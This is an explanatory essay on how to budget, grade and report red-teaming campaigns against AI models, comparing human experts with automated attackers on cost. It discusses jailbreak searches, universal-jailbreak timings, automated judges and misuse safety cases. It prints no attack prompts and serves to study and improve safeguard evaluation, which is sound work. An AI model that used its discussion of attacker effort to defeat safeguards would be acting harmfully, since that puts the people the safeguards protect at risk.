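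That correction may penalize Best-of-N too heavily. It assumes each goal depends on one reported success, but a goal with several reported successes is more likely to include a real one, and the paper recommends collecting several per goal. The paper also reports that four other judges did little better than chance, but those were older models, and they were tested only on responses that the first judge had marked as harmful. Leaving out obvious refusals makes grading much harder than in an ordinary campaign.

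The human graders also counted a response as harmful if the target complied, even when the instructions it gave wouldn't have worked. A developer concerned only with usable instructions would confirm fewer failures.

### Human and model graders

Grading is a kind of evaluation, with its own costs and errors. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people graded TikTok comments for hate speech at a cost of 8.3 cents per comment, while OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so for about 0.1 cents. The paper describes the gap as about tenfold, but its figures work out to nearly eightyfold. The people were online workers paid about £9 an hour, and a specialist in cybersecurity or biology would cost far more.

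Some human grades are also unusable. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of a language task unrelated to safety, paid online workers $40.98 per 100 examples but had to discard many workers' data, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students, at $68.75, had a higher initial price but ended up cheaper.

Models can grade about as consistently as people when they have a reference answer. In *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 agreed on 96% and 95% of 100 answers with two human graders, who agreed with each other on 97%. *Chain of Risk* (2026) used two smaller models to grade both reasoning and final answers. These models agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, though on only 80 samples.

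A judge that agrees well with people on a balanced sample can still produce many false reports when unsafe answers are rare. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that process audio, agreed with people on 91% of 500 answers. It caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers but also marked 43 of 314 safe ones as unsafe, a false positive rate of about 14%. In all 43, the target model had refused and then discussed related but harmless material. If only 1% of answers were unsafe, this judge would mark about 14.5% as unsafe, and 93% of the answers it marked would be safe.

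Papers also use "false positive rate" in different ways. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a rate of 3.7% for its judge, which is 10 safe responses wrongly marked unsafe out of all 270 responses. The paper's other figures imply that only about 75 responses were safe, so the FPR in the formula is about 13%. The judge also missed 26 unsafe responses, and the paper concludes that its success rates are lower bounds. That is reasonable for a sample in which most responses were unsafe, but the same judge would overstate the success rate in a campaign with few real successes.

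A judge's error rates can also differ between the things being compared. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two targets both fail half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge misses more failures on the first target and raises more false alarms on the second. The same could happen when comparing a person's fluent conversations with a program's garbled text, since the two may draw different kinds of response. For this reason, *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers not to assume that one set of error rates fits everything they compare.

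### Correcting many model grades with a few human ones

If people grade a sample of the responses, researchers can estimate TPR and FPR and turn the formula round:

α = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the earlier example, this gives (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), or 1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows how to calculate a confidence interval that allows for errors in these estimates. These errors matter a lot when successes are rare. If the 2% comes from 4 mistakes on 200 unsuccessful attempts, the true FPR could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%. The corrected success rate could then be anywhere from zero to about 2.6%.

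Human graders can reduce this uncertainty by focusing on the kind of response that contributes most to it. In this example, graders following the rule that Lee and colleagues derive would grade about 15 unsuccessful attempts for every successful one.

It may still be better to have people grade a random sample and ignore the model. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out when a mixture is better. In their method, a cheap grader grades every response and an expensive one grades some of them. The differences between the two sets of grades are used to correct the cheap grader's average. For yes-or-no grades and a random sample, the mixture beats using only the expensive grader if

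judge's error rate < α × (1 − α) × H / (H + M),

where H is the cost of a human grade and M the cost of a model grade. If M is very small, the judge has to be wrong less often than α × (1 − α). That allows an error rate of almost 25% when half the attempts succeed, but only about 1% when one in a hundred does. At a true rate of 1%, a judge that called every attempt unsuccessful would be wrong only 1% of the time, so a useful judge has to do better than that.

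The judge in the example is wrong on 2.08% of responses, so it fails the condition. If half the attempts succeeded, it would be wrong on 6% and pass easily. When the condition holds, the best share for people to grade is

√[(M / H) × error rate / (α × (1 − α) − error rate)].

If a human grade costs 80 times as much as a model grade, people should grade about 6% of the responses. Combining human and model grades this way gives the same precision as human grading alone for about a third of the budget.

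Using the model alone is even cheaper, but its errors don't average out. In the 1% example, its estimate would be about 2.9% no matter how many responses it graded. The mixture is more accurate once the budget is large enough to bring its random error below that bias.

A judge that fails the condition may still help if researchers use its verdicts differently. In the example, about 31% of the responses it reports as successes are real, compared with 0.1% of the rest. Researchers can replace each yes or no with the matching probability and have people grade more of the responses where the judge is most likely to be wrong. Under Angelopoulos and colleagues' formulas for this approach, people should grade nearly all the reported successes and about 7% of the rest, for about a quarter of the total cost of human grading alone. This assumes that the probabilities are already known, but estimating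 them also takes some human grades.

In one of the researchers' own tests, the mixture needed about 40% of the budget to estimate how often one chatbot's answers beat another's. The expensive grader was a larger AI model, and the researchers could estimate the cheap grader's errors from earlier comparisons. The gains were smaller when they first had to grade 200 examples with the expensive grader.

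These conditions apply to measuring a success rate. When the goal is to find failures to repair, even the uncorrected judge saves a great deal of work. In the table above, people take 480 hours to check the machine's 2,880 reports and confirm 900 successes. At the same speed, they would need nearly 17,000 hours to read all 100,000 responses and would find only 100 more successes.

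## Money as a common unit

Expert hours, model calls, rented machines and prizes all cost money, so each campaign's expenses can be added into a single total. The total also fits a buyer's decision, since a company with $50,000 for testing can spend it on human or machine evaluators.

In the invented example at the start, which evaluator did better depended on the unit. If an expert hour costs $100, a campaign costs $20,020 for the human team and $15,000 for the machine, or about $1,670 and $750 per confirmed failure. Charging all the setup to the first campaign makes the human team cheaper, at $1,835 per failure compared with $4,250 for the machine. The result also depends on the assumed wage, because without setup the machine is cheaper per failure only if an expert hour costs more than about $21.

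*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) argues that a company choosing a system for its product should compare costs in dollars, because it will pay in dollars. It argues that a researcher who wants to know which model design works better should avoid dollars, because prices change and a large provider may be able to charge less for the same work. Researchers usually use the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) or the amount of computing instead.

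Those measures can disagree, as *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) showed. A model that applies the same parameters several times has few parameters but needs a lot of computing. A sparse model, which uses only some of its parameters for each input, can have many parameters but need little computing. Either measure can also mislead a buyer. Mistral, a French AI company, advertised its sparse models with a chart that counted only the parameters in use at any moment. On that chart, Mixtral 8x7B appeared to cost about the same as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but Kapoor and colleagues found one provider charging twice as much for Mixtral.

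### What ARTEMIS cost

The university study of ARTEMIS gives prices for both people and machines, although it tested a computer network rather than an AI model. Its abstract compares $18 an hour for "certain ARTEMIS variants" with $60 an hour for a professional, but the configuration that came second cost $59 an hour. That configuration made 9 valid submissions out of 11, compared with 6 out of 11 for the $18 configuration.

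The agents' hourly rates in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* cover only the fees for using AI models. The researchers divided each agent's bill ($944.07 and $291.47) by the 16 hours the agent ran, although they scored only the first ten. The rates exclude the work of building ARTEMIS and supervising it. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network.

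The $60 hourly rate is an average American salary divided by a year's working hours. It leaves out benefits, equipment and a consulting firm's overhead. The study's participants received a flat $2,000 for at least ten hours of work, or up to $200 an hour.

The table shows the cost per valid flaw, assuming everyone worked ten hours and the agents' bills grew at a steady rate. The first row uses the published hourly rates, and each other row changes one assumption.

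| | $18 configuration | $59 configuration | Average professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hourly rates | $30 | $66 | $87 |
| Professionals receive the actual $2,000 fee | $30 | $66 | $290 |
| Professionals earn $20 an hour | $30 | $66 | $29 |
| The agent needs a monitor at $30 an hour | $80 | $99 | $87 |
| Each submission takes an hour to check, at $60 | $140 | $139 | $149 |

The $20 wage, the monitor's pay and the hour of checking are invented because the paper doesn't report these costs, but they are plausible enough to show how easily the result changes. Security professionals in many countries earn far less than Americans do, and at $20 an hour the average participant would cost less per flaw than either configuration. If the monitor earns more than about $19 an hour, the $59 configuration costs more than the average professional at the published rate. The study's monitors were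 computer science students, so their actual pay could be above or below $19 an hour.

Including the cost of checking submissions nearly removes the cost difference between human and machine evaluators. Five of the $18 machine configuration's 11 submissions were false or duplicates, compared with two of the professionals' 71.

The best people also cost less per flaw than the average. The two professionals who each found 13 valid flaws cost about $46 per flaw at the $60 rate, less than the configuration's $59. That helps a buyer only if it can identify such people before hiring them.

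Eliot Jones, who co-wrote the paper, works at Gray Swan, which sells an automated red teamer. In *Conducting The First Live Enterprise Comparison Between Agents and Human Professionals*, Jones (2025) writes that agents can outperform seasoned professionals "at a fraction of the cost". For the configuration that came second, this is true compared with the $2,000 fee, since ten hours cost about $590, but not compared with the salary, which the paper uses. Jones also describes ARTEMIS as working without human oversight. Nobody seems to have directed it, but someone, paid or volunteer, watched it throughout.

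Cost per flaw also has the weakness of rewarding an evaluator for stopping early. In the study, OpenAI's coding agent Codex stopped after 17 minutes with 4 valid flaws. The paper doesn't give its cost, but at $18 an hour it would have cost about $5, or less than $1.50 per flaw. That is far less than anyone else in the study, even though Codex came eleventh out of 15.

A buyer who wants more than the first few flaws should look at the cost of each additional one. Over ten hours, the $59-an-hour configuration cost $408 more than the $18-an-hour one and found three more valid flaws, or $136 per extra flaw. It also found five critical flaws, while the other found two, so the extra money may be well spent. But the researchers ran each configuration only once, and a second run could easily change these numbers.

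### Falling prices

The price of AI changes much faster than wages do. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach various scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents per question.

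How fast the cost of reaching a given score falls depends on the task and on how long ago models first reached that score. Costs fell 7- to 10-fold a year on games and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. The cost falls about 75-fold a year when a score is first reached, but 4.7-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate for frontier models, roughly 5- to 10-fold a year.

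These estimates concern benchmark scores, which Roodman and Bye call an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the quality-adjusted price per token fell, but the data did not establish that the price of a completed task fell too. A reasoning model may use many more tokens than an older model, which can cancel out a lower price per token. Nobody seems to have measured how fast the cost of finding a failure by red teaming is falling. That cost may fall more slowly than the cost of answering exam questions, because targets become harder to attack.

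Suppose, though, that the 13-fold rate applied to ARTEMIS. A year after the study, the model fees for running the $59 configuration for ten hours would drop from $590 to about $45, and the fees per valid flaw from $66 to $5. If each submission still took an hour to check, the full cost per flaw would fall only from $139 to $78, and checking would account for 94% of it. As models get cheaper, human supervision and checking make up a larger share of the cost of an automated campaign.

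The fall in price also comes partly from switching to newer models, as in the example of o3 and GPT-5.6 Luna. An evaluator who switches has to measure the success rate again, because a new model that matches an older one on a science exam may be better or worse at finding failures, or may refuse the task.

### List prices and the cost of computing

The price of a token can move independently of the cost of the computing behind it. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices plunged in 2026 while the price of renting GPUs rose. Phillips attributes the drop to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. If two evaluators had each run the same campaign at the start and end of the year, the one buying tokens would probably have reported a falling cost and the one renting GPUs a rising cost.

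Some prices are also below cost. Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money and that their low-cost subscriptions were among the most heavily subsidised products. A tester using such a subscription may pay much less than one who pays by the token for the same queries. The subsidy saves the buyer money while it lasts, but a researcher who relies on the subsidised price to compare the resources that people and machines use would miss the part of the machine's cost that investors are paying.

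Human work can be underpriced too. Dziemian and colleagues describe a public prompt-injection competition that offered $40,000 in prizes and attracted 464 participants, an average of about $86 per person. Many must have worked without pay. An organiser can reasonably count only the prizes and its own expenses, but a company that hired the same people for the same hours would pay far more.

When a developer tests its own model on its own chips, its cost is the value of what it could otherwise have done with the chips, such as serving customers or training another model. It doesn't pay the list price.

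### Cheap and expensive attackers at equal spending

A budget in dollars can buy many queries from a cheap attacking model or fewer from an expensive one. The earlier formula for expected time works here with price in place of time. If a query costs d dollars and has a probability p of success, the expected cost of the first success is

d/p.

Suppose a small model's queries cost 1 cent each and succeed once in 2,000 tries, while a large model's cost 50 cents each and succeed once in 50. The first success costs $20 on average with the small model and $25 with the large one, because the large model's queries are 40 times as likely to succeed but 50 times as expensive.

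An evaluator rarely knows p in advance, especially for rare failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a small trial could show which model to use. Two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote queries meant to draw out harmful information about chemical and biological substances. Each query has its own probability of producing a chosen harmful output, and the goal was to find the query with the highest probability. The budget paid for 10,000 to 90,000 Haiku queries, or for fewer Sonnet queries at an assumed 10 to 100 times the price per query.

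Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in n is expected to exceed, which is roughly the highest probability among n queries. To forecast Q(n) for larger n, Jones and colleagues assume that −log Q(n) shrinks by the same factor each time n is multiplied by ten. They estimate this factor from the ten queries with the highest probabilities in the trial. For example, if Q(n) is 0.01% for 100 queries and 0.1% for 1,000, the factor is 0.75, and the forecast for 10,000 queries is about 0.56%.

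The forecast chose the better model in 63% of 223 settings. Always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time, so the improvement is modest. In many settings the two models did about equally well, so a wrong choice made little difference. When the probabilities of the best queries differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time. In one example, Sonnet did better with the same number of queries and improved faster as the number grew, but ten times as many queries from Haiku still gave a better result.

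These budgets don't include the trial, which used 100 to 1,000 queries from each model. If Sonnet costs 100 times as much as Haiku, 100 trial queries from Sonnet cost as much as 10,000 from Haiku, which is the entire smallest budget. A small gain in accuracy would not justify that expense.

The budgets also cover only writing the queries, not running the target on them. Suppose writing a query costs 1 cent with the cheap model and 10 cents with the expensive one, and running the target costs 5 cents. Each query then costs 6 cents or 15 cents in total, so the same budget covers only 2.5 times as many queries from the cheap model, rather than ten times. When the target is expensive to run, spending more on writing each query makes sense.

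### Plotting results against cost

A comparison at one budget doesn't show how the methods would compare at other budgets, so some researchers plot accuracy against cost. The methods that no other method dominates form the Pareto frontier, and a buyer should normally choose one of them.

*AI Agents That Matter* used such a plot to test three elaborate coding agents on a benchmark of 164 programming problems. Kapoor and colleagues compared them with some very simple methods. One asked a model for an answer up to five times, raising the temperature after each answer that failed the example tests. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from the best agent's. Of the three agents, Reflexion and LDB cost over 50% more than this method, and LATS cost over 50 times as much. The agents' developers had not reported cost as a main result.

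Another simple method started with a cheap model and moved to more expensive ones only when an answer failed the tests. It was more accurate than a version of LDB that used GPT-3.5 and cost less than half as much. Letting a machine try each goal before a person takes over, as in the earlier plan, saves money in the same way.

Kapoor and colleagues draw the frontier with straight lines between methods, because a user can mix them. Suppose one attack achieves 40% of goals at $1 per goal, and another achieves 70% at $11. Using each on a random half of the goals achieves 55% at an average of $6. An attack that achieves 50% at $6 is therefore a poor choice, even though neither of the other two is both cheaper and more successful.

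Measuring usage in dollars rather than tokens can change which methods are on the frontier. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine benchmarks and plotted accuracy against both dollars and tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of eight benchmarks, but on the dollar frontier for only one. It used tokens efficiently, but each input token cost 150 times as much as one from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Users can update the prices on the leaderboard to keep the dollar plot current.

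Prices had a similar effect in *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), a benchmark. The cheapest configuration read 2.6 times as many tokens as OpenAI's Astra did at medium reasoning effort, but cost about 2% as much. Raising Astra to maximum effort made the same task cost a median of 5.3 times as much without improving the score.

A plot of cost can include people only if it uses dollars instead of tokens. At the published rates, the $59-an-hour configuration of ARTEMIS dominates the average professional, with 9 valid flaws for $590 compared with 6.9 for $600. Paying someone more than $1 an hour to monitor ARTEMIS would end this dominance, because ARTEMIS would then cost more than the professional. The configuration doesn't dominate the two best professionals, who found 13 each for $600.

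### Resources that money cannot buy

Some resources are limited whatever an organisation is willing to pay. Only a few people may have clearance to test a model for biological risks, and clearing another could take months. Time before a release is also limited, unless the developer delays it. Spending more on machines can often speed up an evaluation. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* cut its testing time from weeks to hours by using hundreds of virtual machines at once. But hiring ten experts for a day is not the same as hiring one for ten days, because each expert has to learn about the target first.

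When specialists' time is scarce, their wage can badly understate its value. Suppose specialists earn $100 an hour and a lab has two ways of testing a model that find the same failures. The first takes 100 specialist hours and $2,000 of computing, for a total of $12,000. The second takes 20 hours and $22,000 of computing, for a total of $24,000. The first costs half as much, but if the lab has five models to test before release and only 100 specialist hours, it can test just one model the first way and all five the second way.

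The second method costs an extra $20,000 in computing and saves 80 specialist hours, or $250 for each hour saved. It is the better choice if another specialist hour is worth more than $250 to the lab. Economists call the value of one more unit of a limited resource its shadow price. For a lab that would otherwise release four models untested, the shadow price of a specialist hour could be many times the wage, and a lab that used the wage to compare costs would then choose the wrong method.

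## Choosing a budget that fits the claim, and reporting it

The right budget for a comparison depends on what the researcher wants to claim, just as the right method for a lab can depend on whether it is short of specialists or money. The table lists four common claims.

| Claim | Budget it needs |
|---|---|
| This method is the better purchase | Everything the buyer will have to pay, including setup and checking |
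| A real attacker would need this much effort | The attacker's access, skill, money and time |
| This search idea is better | Equal tests and equal tuning |
| The model can fail this badly | Best effort from both people and machines |

A developer choosing what to buy doesn't need equal budgets. It can compare a human team that works 200 hours with a machine that sends 500,000 queries, as long as each total cost is what the developer would pay from now on, leaving out anything it has already spent.

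A researcher who claims to have a better search method needs to compare methods on equal budgets, because otherwise the result may reflect speed or preparation. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) comes close to such a comparison. The team, working for the non-profit research group FAR.AI, built jailbreaks by combining 67 mostly public techniques. A program drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer chose another 500. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five subjects, such as chemistry or cybersecurity.

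On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert's were universal. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the figures were 18 and 231. Per combination tested, the expert's were about 12 times as likely as the random ones to be universal on Grok and 26 times as likely on Gemini.

The expert clearly chose better combinations, but that doesn't show the expert had a better search method. Although both sides had the same number of tests, the expert knew which techniques had worked before and left out those likely to fail. A program tuned with the same information might have closed much of the gap.

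A buyer also can't tell from the result which to choose. Random search cost about $58 in model fees for each universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5, and an expert paid $100 an hour would cost that much after 35 minutes. Random search may therefore be cheaper for finding one jailbreak, even if the expert is cheaper when the buyer wants hundreds.

### The effort a real attacker would need

The UK government's AI Security Institute measures safeguards partly by how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes tests of two systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes of expert time for the first system and more than seven hours for the second.

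The time a jailbreak takes also depends on the subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team, which Davies leads, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

These figures are easy to over-interpret. The seven hours come from one test. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, one success after seven hours is compatible with an average anywhere from about 2 hours to 280. The six hours are how long a team took, so the total expert time could be several times higher. Counting expert hours also leaves out computing. In another test that The Star describes, the team used a program to send thousands of automated queries.

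The time an expert needs also differs from the time an attacker would need. The institute expects a novice would take far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack. But the 10-minute test used a publicly known weakness, and a novice who finds a published method can skip most of the work.

A developer has to describe the attacker before it can turn expert hours into a claim about risk. It can do this in a safety case, which the UK Ministry of Defence defines, roughly, as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting (quoted in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). In one kind of safety case, the developer argues that the model isn't capable of helping with an attack. In another, the developer accepts that it is capable but argues that the safeguards are good enough, which requires some measure of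 how hard they are to defeat.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out an argument of the second kind for a hypothetical developer. The attacker in this argument has little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

Specialists first write a set of requests that such an attacker would need answered. Red teamers then try to get the model to answer them. For each red teamer, the developer plots a separate curve of requests answered against time spent, so that one attacker isn't credited with the successes of a whole crowd. When a red teamer triggers a ban, the developer adds a time penalty instead of closing the account, because closing it would waste the red teamer's time and make the results more erratic. The penalty is based on how long a second team takes to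 get around the identity checks.

The developer then estimates how many attackers would give up. Suppose an attacker needs 60 answers and can make use of three a day, so an attack with an unprotected model takes 20 days. If getting 60 answers past the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attack takes 50. If 40% of attackers would persist for 20 days but only 10% for 50, the safeguards stop three quarters of the attacks that would otherwise get that far. If the safeguards add only one day, they stop almost none. (These figures are invented.)

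The red team in this plan should be better than the attacker. Clymer and colleagues would hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, pay them bonuses for success and exclude anyone with shares in the company. The red team would have at least as much money and information as the attacker, and could attempt the easiest requests first. Each of these choices tends to shorten the measured time, so the developer is more likely to overestimate the risk than to underestimate it.

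The weakest part of the estimate is probably the number of people who would persist for 50 days, since it comes from expert judgement. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They also think the approach is hard to justify when an attacker could do serious harm with only a few answers.

A measurement of effort can also become outdated as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to continue for months after release, with money to buy jailbreaks on the black market as an attacker might. If the estimated risk is about to exceed the limit, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. In one of their simulations, risk took three months to pass the limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was soon enough, though it might not be for a faster kind of attack.

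### Whether budgets matter for the worst case

There is a strong argument that equal budgets don't matter for showing how badly a model can fail, because one confirmed failure proves that the failure is possible, whatever it cost to find. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof" from their conditions for comparing success rates.

*The Attacker Moves Second* goes further and rejects artificial limits on the attacker's computing, because it aims to find out whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Evaluators in computer security normally assume that the attacker knows the system's design and has ample resources. A defence that falls to a cluster of GPUs in 24 hours isn't secure in this sense, since a determined attacker could rent the cluster. Limiting the stronger evaluator to the weaker one's budget would only stop it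 before it found the problem.

The paper's results support this view. It tested 12 published defences, most with originally reported attack success rates near zero. Stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. A comparison that gave every attacker the same small budget could have left the defences looking as effective as first reported.

But this argument works only for searches that succeed. A search that finds nothing means little unless the reader knows how hard the evaluator tried. The original near-zero rates accurately reported the results of weak searches, which used fixed lists of old attacks or automated methods with little computing. They misled readers, who took them as evidence about the defences.

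Effort also matters when every search succeeds. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so the existence of a jailbreak doesn't distinguish the system that took 10 minutes to break from the one that took seven hours. *The Attacker Moves Second* itself accepts that a defence can be secure if breaking it would take more computing than current technology can provide, which is a claim about the attacker's budget.

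An evaluator testing for the worst case should use the best people and the best machines available, even if their budgets differ, and report what each used.

### Searches that end without success

Suppose testers spend 60 expert hours on a target and find nothing. If the chance of success is the same in every hour, and success takes m hours on average, the chance of finding nothing in T hours is

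e^(−T/m).

This falls to 5% when T is about three times m, which statisticians call the rule of three. The 60 hours therefore support the claim, with 95% confidence, that success takes at least 20 hours on average. Claiming an average of at least 100 hours with the same confidence would take about 300 hours without a success.

A developer can also start from the claim and work out the budget. Suppose it wants 95% confidence that an attacker with 40 hours has less than a 10% chance of success. If the true chance were 10%, the probability that 29 independent testers all failed would be 0.9^29, or just under 5%. So the developer needs 29 testers who each spend 40 hours and find nothing, or 1,160 expert hours. At $100 an hour, that costs $116,000. The testers also have to be at least as capable as the attacker and use different approaches, since 29 people who all try the same thing provide little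 more evidence than one.

Neither the random search nor the expert found a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so Timm and colleagues used the rule of three to put a lower bound on the cost of finding one. Under this rule, if none of 1,000 random combinations works, the share that would work is probably below 3 in 1,000, so a random search would have to try at least 333 on average to find one that does. They report the cost as more than $14,200.

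This is much better than leaving the two models out or calling them unbreakable, but the $14,200 is a lower limit on the average cost, and a lucky attacker may spend less. If exactly 3 combinations in 1,000 worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding one within the first 100. Although their formula depends on each model's price, Timm and colleagues give the same figure for all 12 pairs of model and subject in which random search found nothing. The figure therefore seems to be a common ceiling and can't show which of these models is harder to break.

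The limit also applies only to random search through these techniques. The researchers left out methods that adjust an attack in response to what the target does, which are often more powerful. FAR.AI warns in its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), that finding nothing is "not a certificate of safety". And the attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case has up to $30,000, so even a reliable limit of $14,200 wouldn't rule out a jailbreak within that budget.

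A search can also find nothing because the judge missed a success. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human grades on 600 responses. It missed about 24% of successes and counted about 2% of failures as successes. At those rates, a jailbreak would have to work on about 98% of requests for the judge to record the required 75% success rate.

The judge's miss rate ranged from 11% in cybersecurity to 33% in biology. The sample also included 200 responses from earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models, but none was a real success, so we can't estimate from them how often the judge would miss a success from those companies' models. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they may have undercounted jailbreaks, but they don't think this changes the ranking. That seems right for a gap as large as 63 to zero, though the zero itself is more doubtful.

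A time estimate needs to include unsuccessful searches even when other searches succeed. Suppose five testers attack the same target. One succeeds after 2 hours and another after 5. One gives up after 3 hours, and two reach the time limit of 8 hours without succeeding. The successful searches took 3.5 hours on average, but the five testers spent 26 hours in total, or 13 hours per success. Li and colleagues' average times for human jailbreaks have the same problem because they cover only successful attacks.

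The chance of success within 5 hours is harder to estimate, because nobody knows whether the tester who gave up after 3 hours would have succeeded in the next two. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients leave a trial early, and usually use the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each person only for as long as they took part. At 2 hours, one of five testers succeeds, which leaves 80% without a success. At 5 hours, one of the three testers still working succeeds, which leaves two thirds of that 80%, or about 53%, so the estimated chance of success within 5 hours is about 47%.

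The estimated chance of success within 5 hours is therefore 47%. Dropping the unfinished searches would give 100%, and treating the early departure as a failure would give 40%. The method assumes that people who stop early would have done as well as those who continue. If they stop because they are stuck, the estimate will be too high. Organisers can avoid most of this problem by paying everyone to work until they succeed or reach the same limit.

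### What to report

A researcher should write down the claim before testing starts, since a budget chosen afterwards can be made to suit the result. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what counts as a success, which goals the claim covers, and the test conditions, including each side's resources and information. They also recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack method.

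The next step is to list every cost separately:

- setup, in expert hours and in computing
- queries, both total and flagged
- elapsed time and machine time
- expert hours spent searching
- expert hours spent checking
- money, with the wages and prices used and their date.

For each item with a limit, readers need both the budget and the expenditure. They also need to know who did the work.

A single total can't replace this list. FAR.AI has published three prices for a universal cybersecurity jailbreak of Grok 4.5, all from the same random search. Its announcement gives $24, which appears to be total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found. The technical report gives $206 for an attacker who tries each combination on 8 requests and tests only the promising ones on about 100. This estimate also allows for near-duplicate jailbreaks. An attacker who runs the full test on every combination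 would pay $954.

Timm and colleagues also varied the size of the tests and the standard for success. The dollar amounts changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models did not, so any of the three prices is enough to identify the weakest model. Estimating what an attacker would pay requires deciding how the attacker would search and adding the cost of building the tools, which all three prices leave out.

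Short summaries can also change the claim. The announcement describes $58 as enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one subject, and random search found no universal jailbreak in biology.

Evaluators should report results as cost curves, with one plot for each important resource. To draw them, they have to record the time, the query number and the money spent at each confirmed failure. These data are hard to reconstruct later. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough. Each curve should also combine several runs or people and show how much they vary.

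The researcher can then check whether one evaluator dominates the other. If so, the dominant evaluator is the better choice at any wage or price, and the researcher doesn't need to convert hours into dollars. Dominance is rare in comparisons between people and machines.

When neither evaluator is the better choice in every case, the most useful result is the crossover, meaning the budget, wage or number of campaigns at which the better choice changes. Readers can apply "the machine is cheaper for anyone who plans at least four campaigns" to their own plans, while an unqualified "the machine is cheaper" may be wrong for half of them.

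### The invented example, reported in full

The same steps apply to the human team and the machine from the first example. An expert hour costs $100 and a query costs $0.01. In the first campaign, the human team costs $2,000 for setup and $20,020 for testing, and finds 12 failures. The machine costs $70,000 for setup and $15,000 for testing, including checking, and finds 20.

Neither evaluator dominates in the first campaign, so the next table shows the cost per confirmed failure, averaged over all campaigns so far. The last column gives the wage above which the machine is cheaper.

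| Campaigns | Human team | Machine | Machine cheaper above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,835 | $4,250 | No wage |
| 2 | $1,752 | $2,500 | $250 an hour |
| 3 | $1,724 | $1,917 | $127 an hour |
| 4 | $1,710 | $1,625 | $90 an hour |
| 10 | $1,685 | $1,100 | $43 an hour |
| Setup already paid | $1,668 | $750 | $21 an hour |

At $100 an hour, the machine becomes cheaper with the fourth campaign. In the first campaign, the human team is cheaper at any wage. The machine uses more expert hours per failure (20, compared with 18.3) and also requires $2,250 for computing and queries, so a higher wage only increases its disadvantage. By the second campaign, the machine's average has fallen to 12.5 expert hours per failure and the human team's to 17.5, so a high enough wage makes the machine cheaper.

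The crossover at four campaigns depends on the machine continuing to find 20 failures for every 12 that the human team finds. With only one campaign each, that difference could be luck. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. If they really find failures at the same rate, the machine becomes cheaper only with the fourteenth campaign. A company planning six campaigns should therefore run a second trial before it buys, if it can do so without paying the full setup cost.

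The crossover is also at 14 campaigns for a company that needs to complete a fixed number of campaigns and doesn't care how many extra failures it finds. The human team costs less in total if the company needs 13 campaigns or fewer.

For an owner who has already paid for setup, the machine is better on nearly every measure. It finds more failures in less time and with half the expert hours, and it costs less in total if experts earn more than about $50 an hour. It uses more queries, but on the developer's own servers these matter only for their price, which the total already includes.

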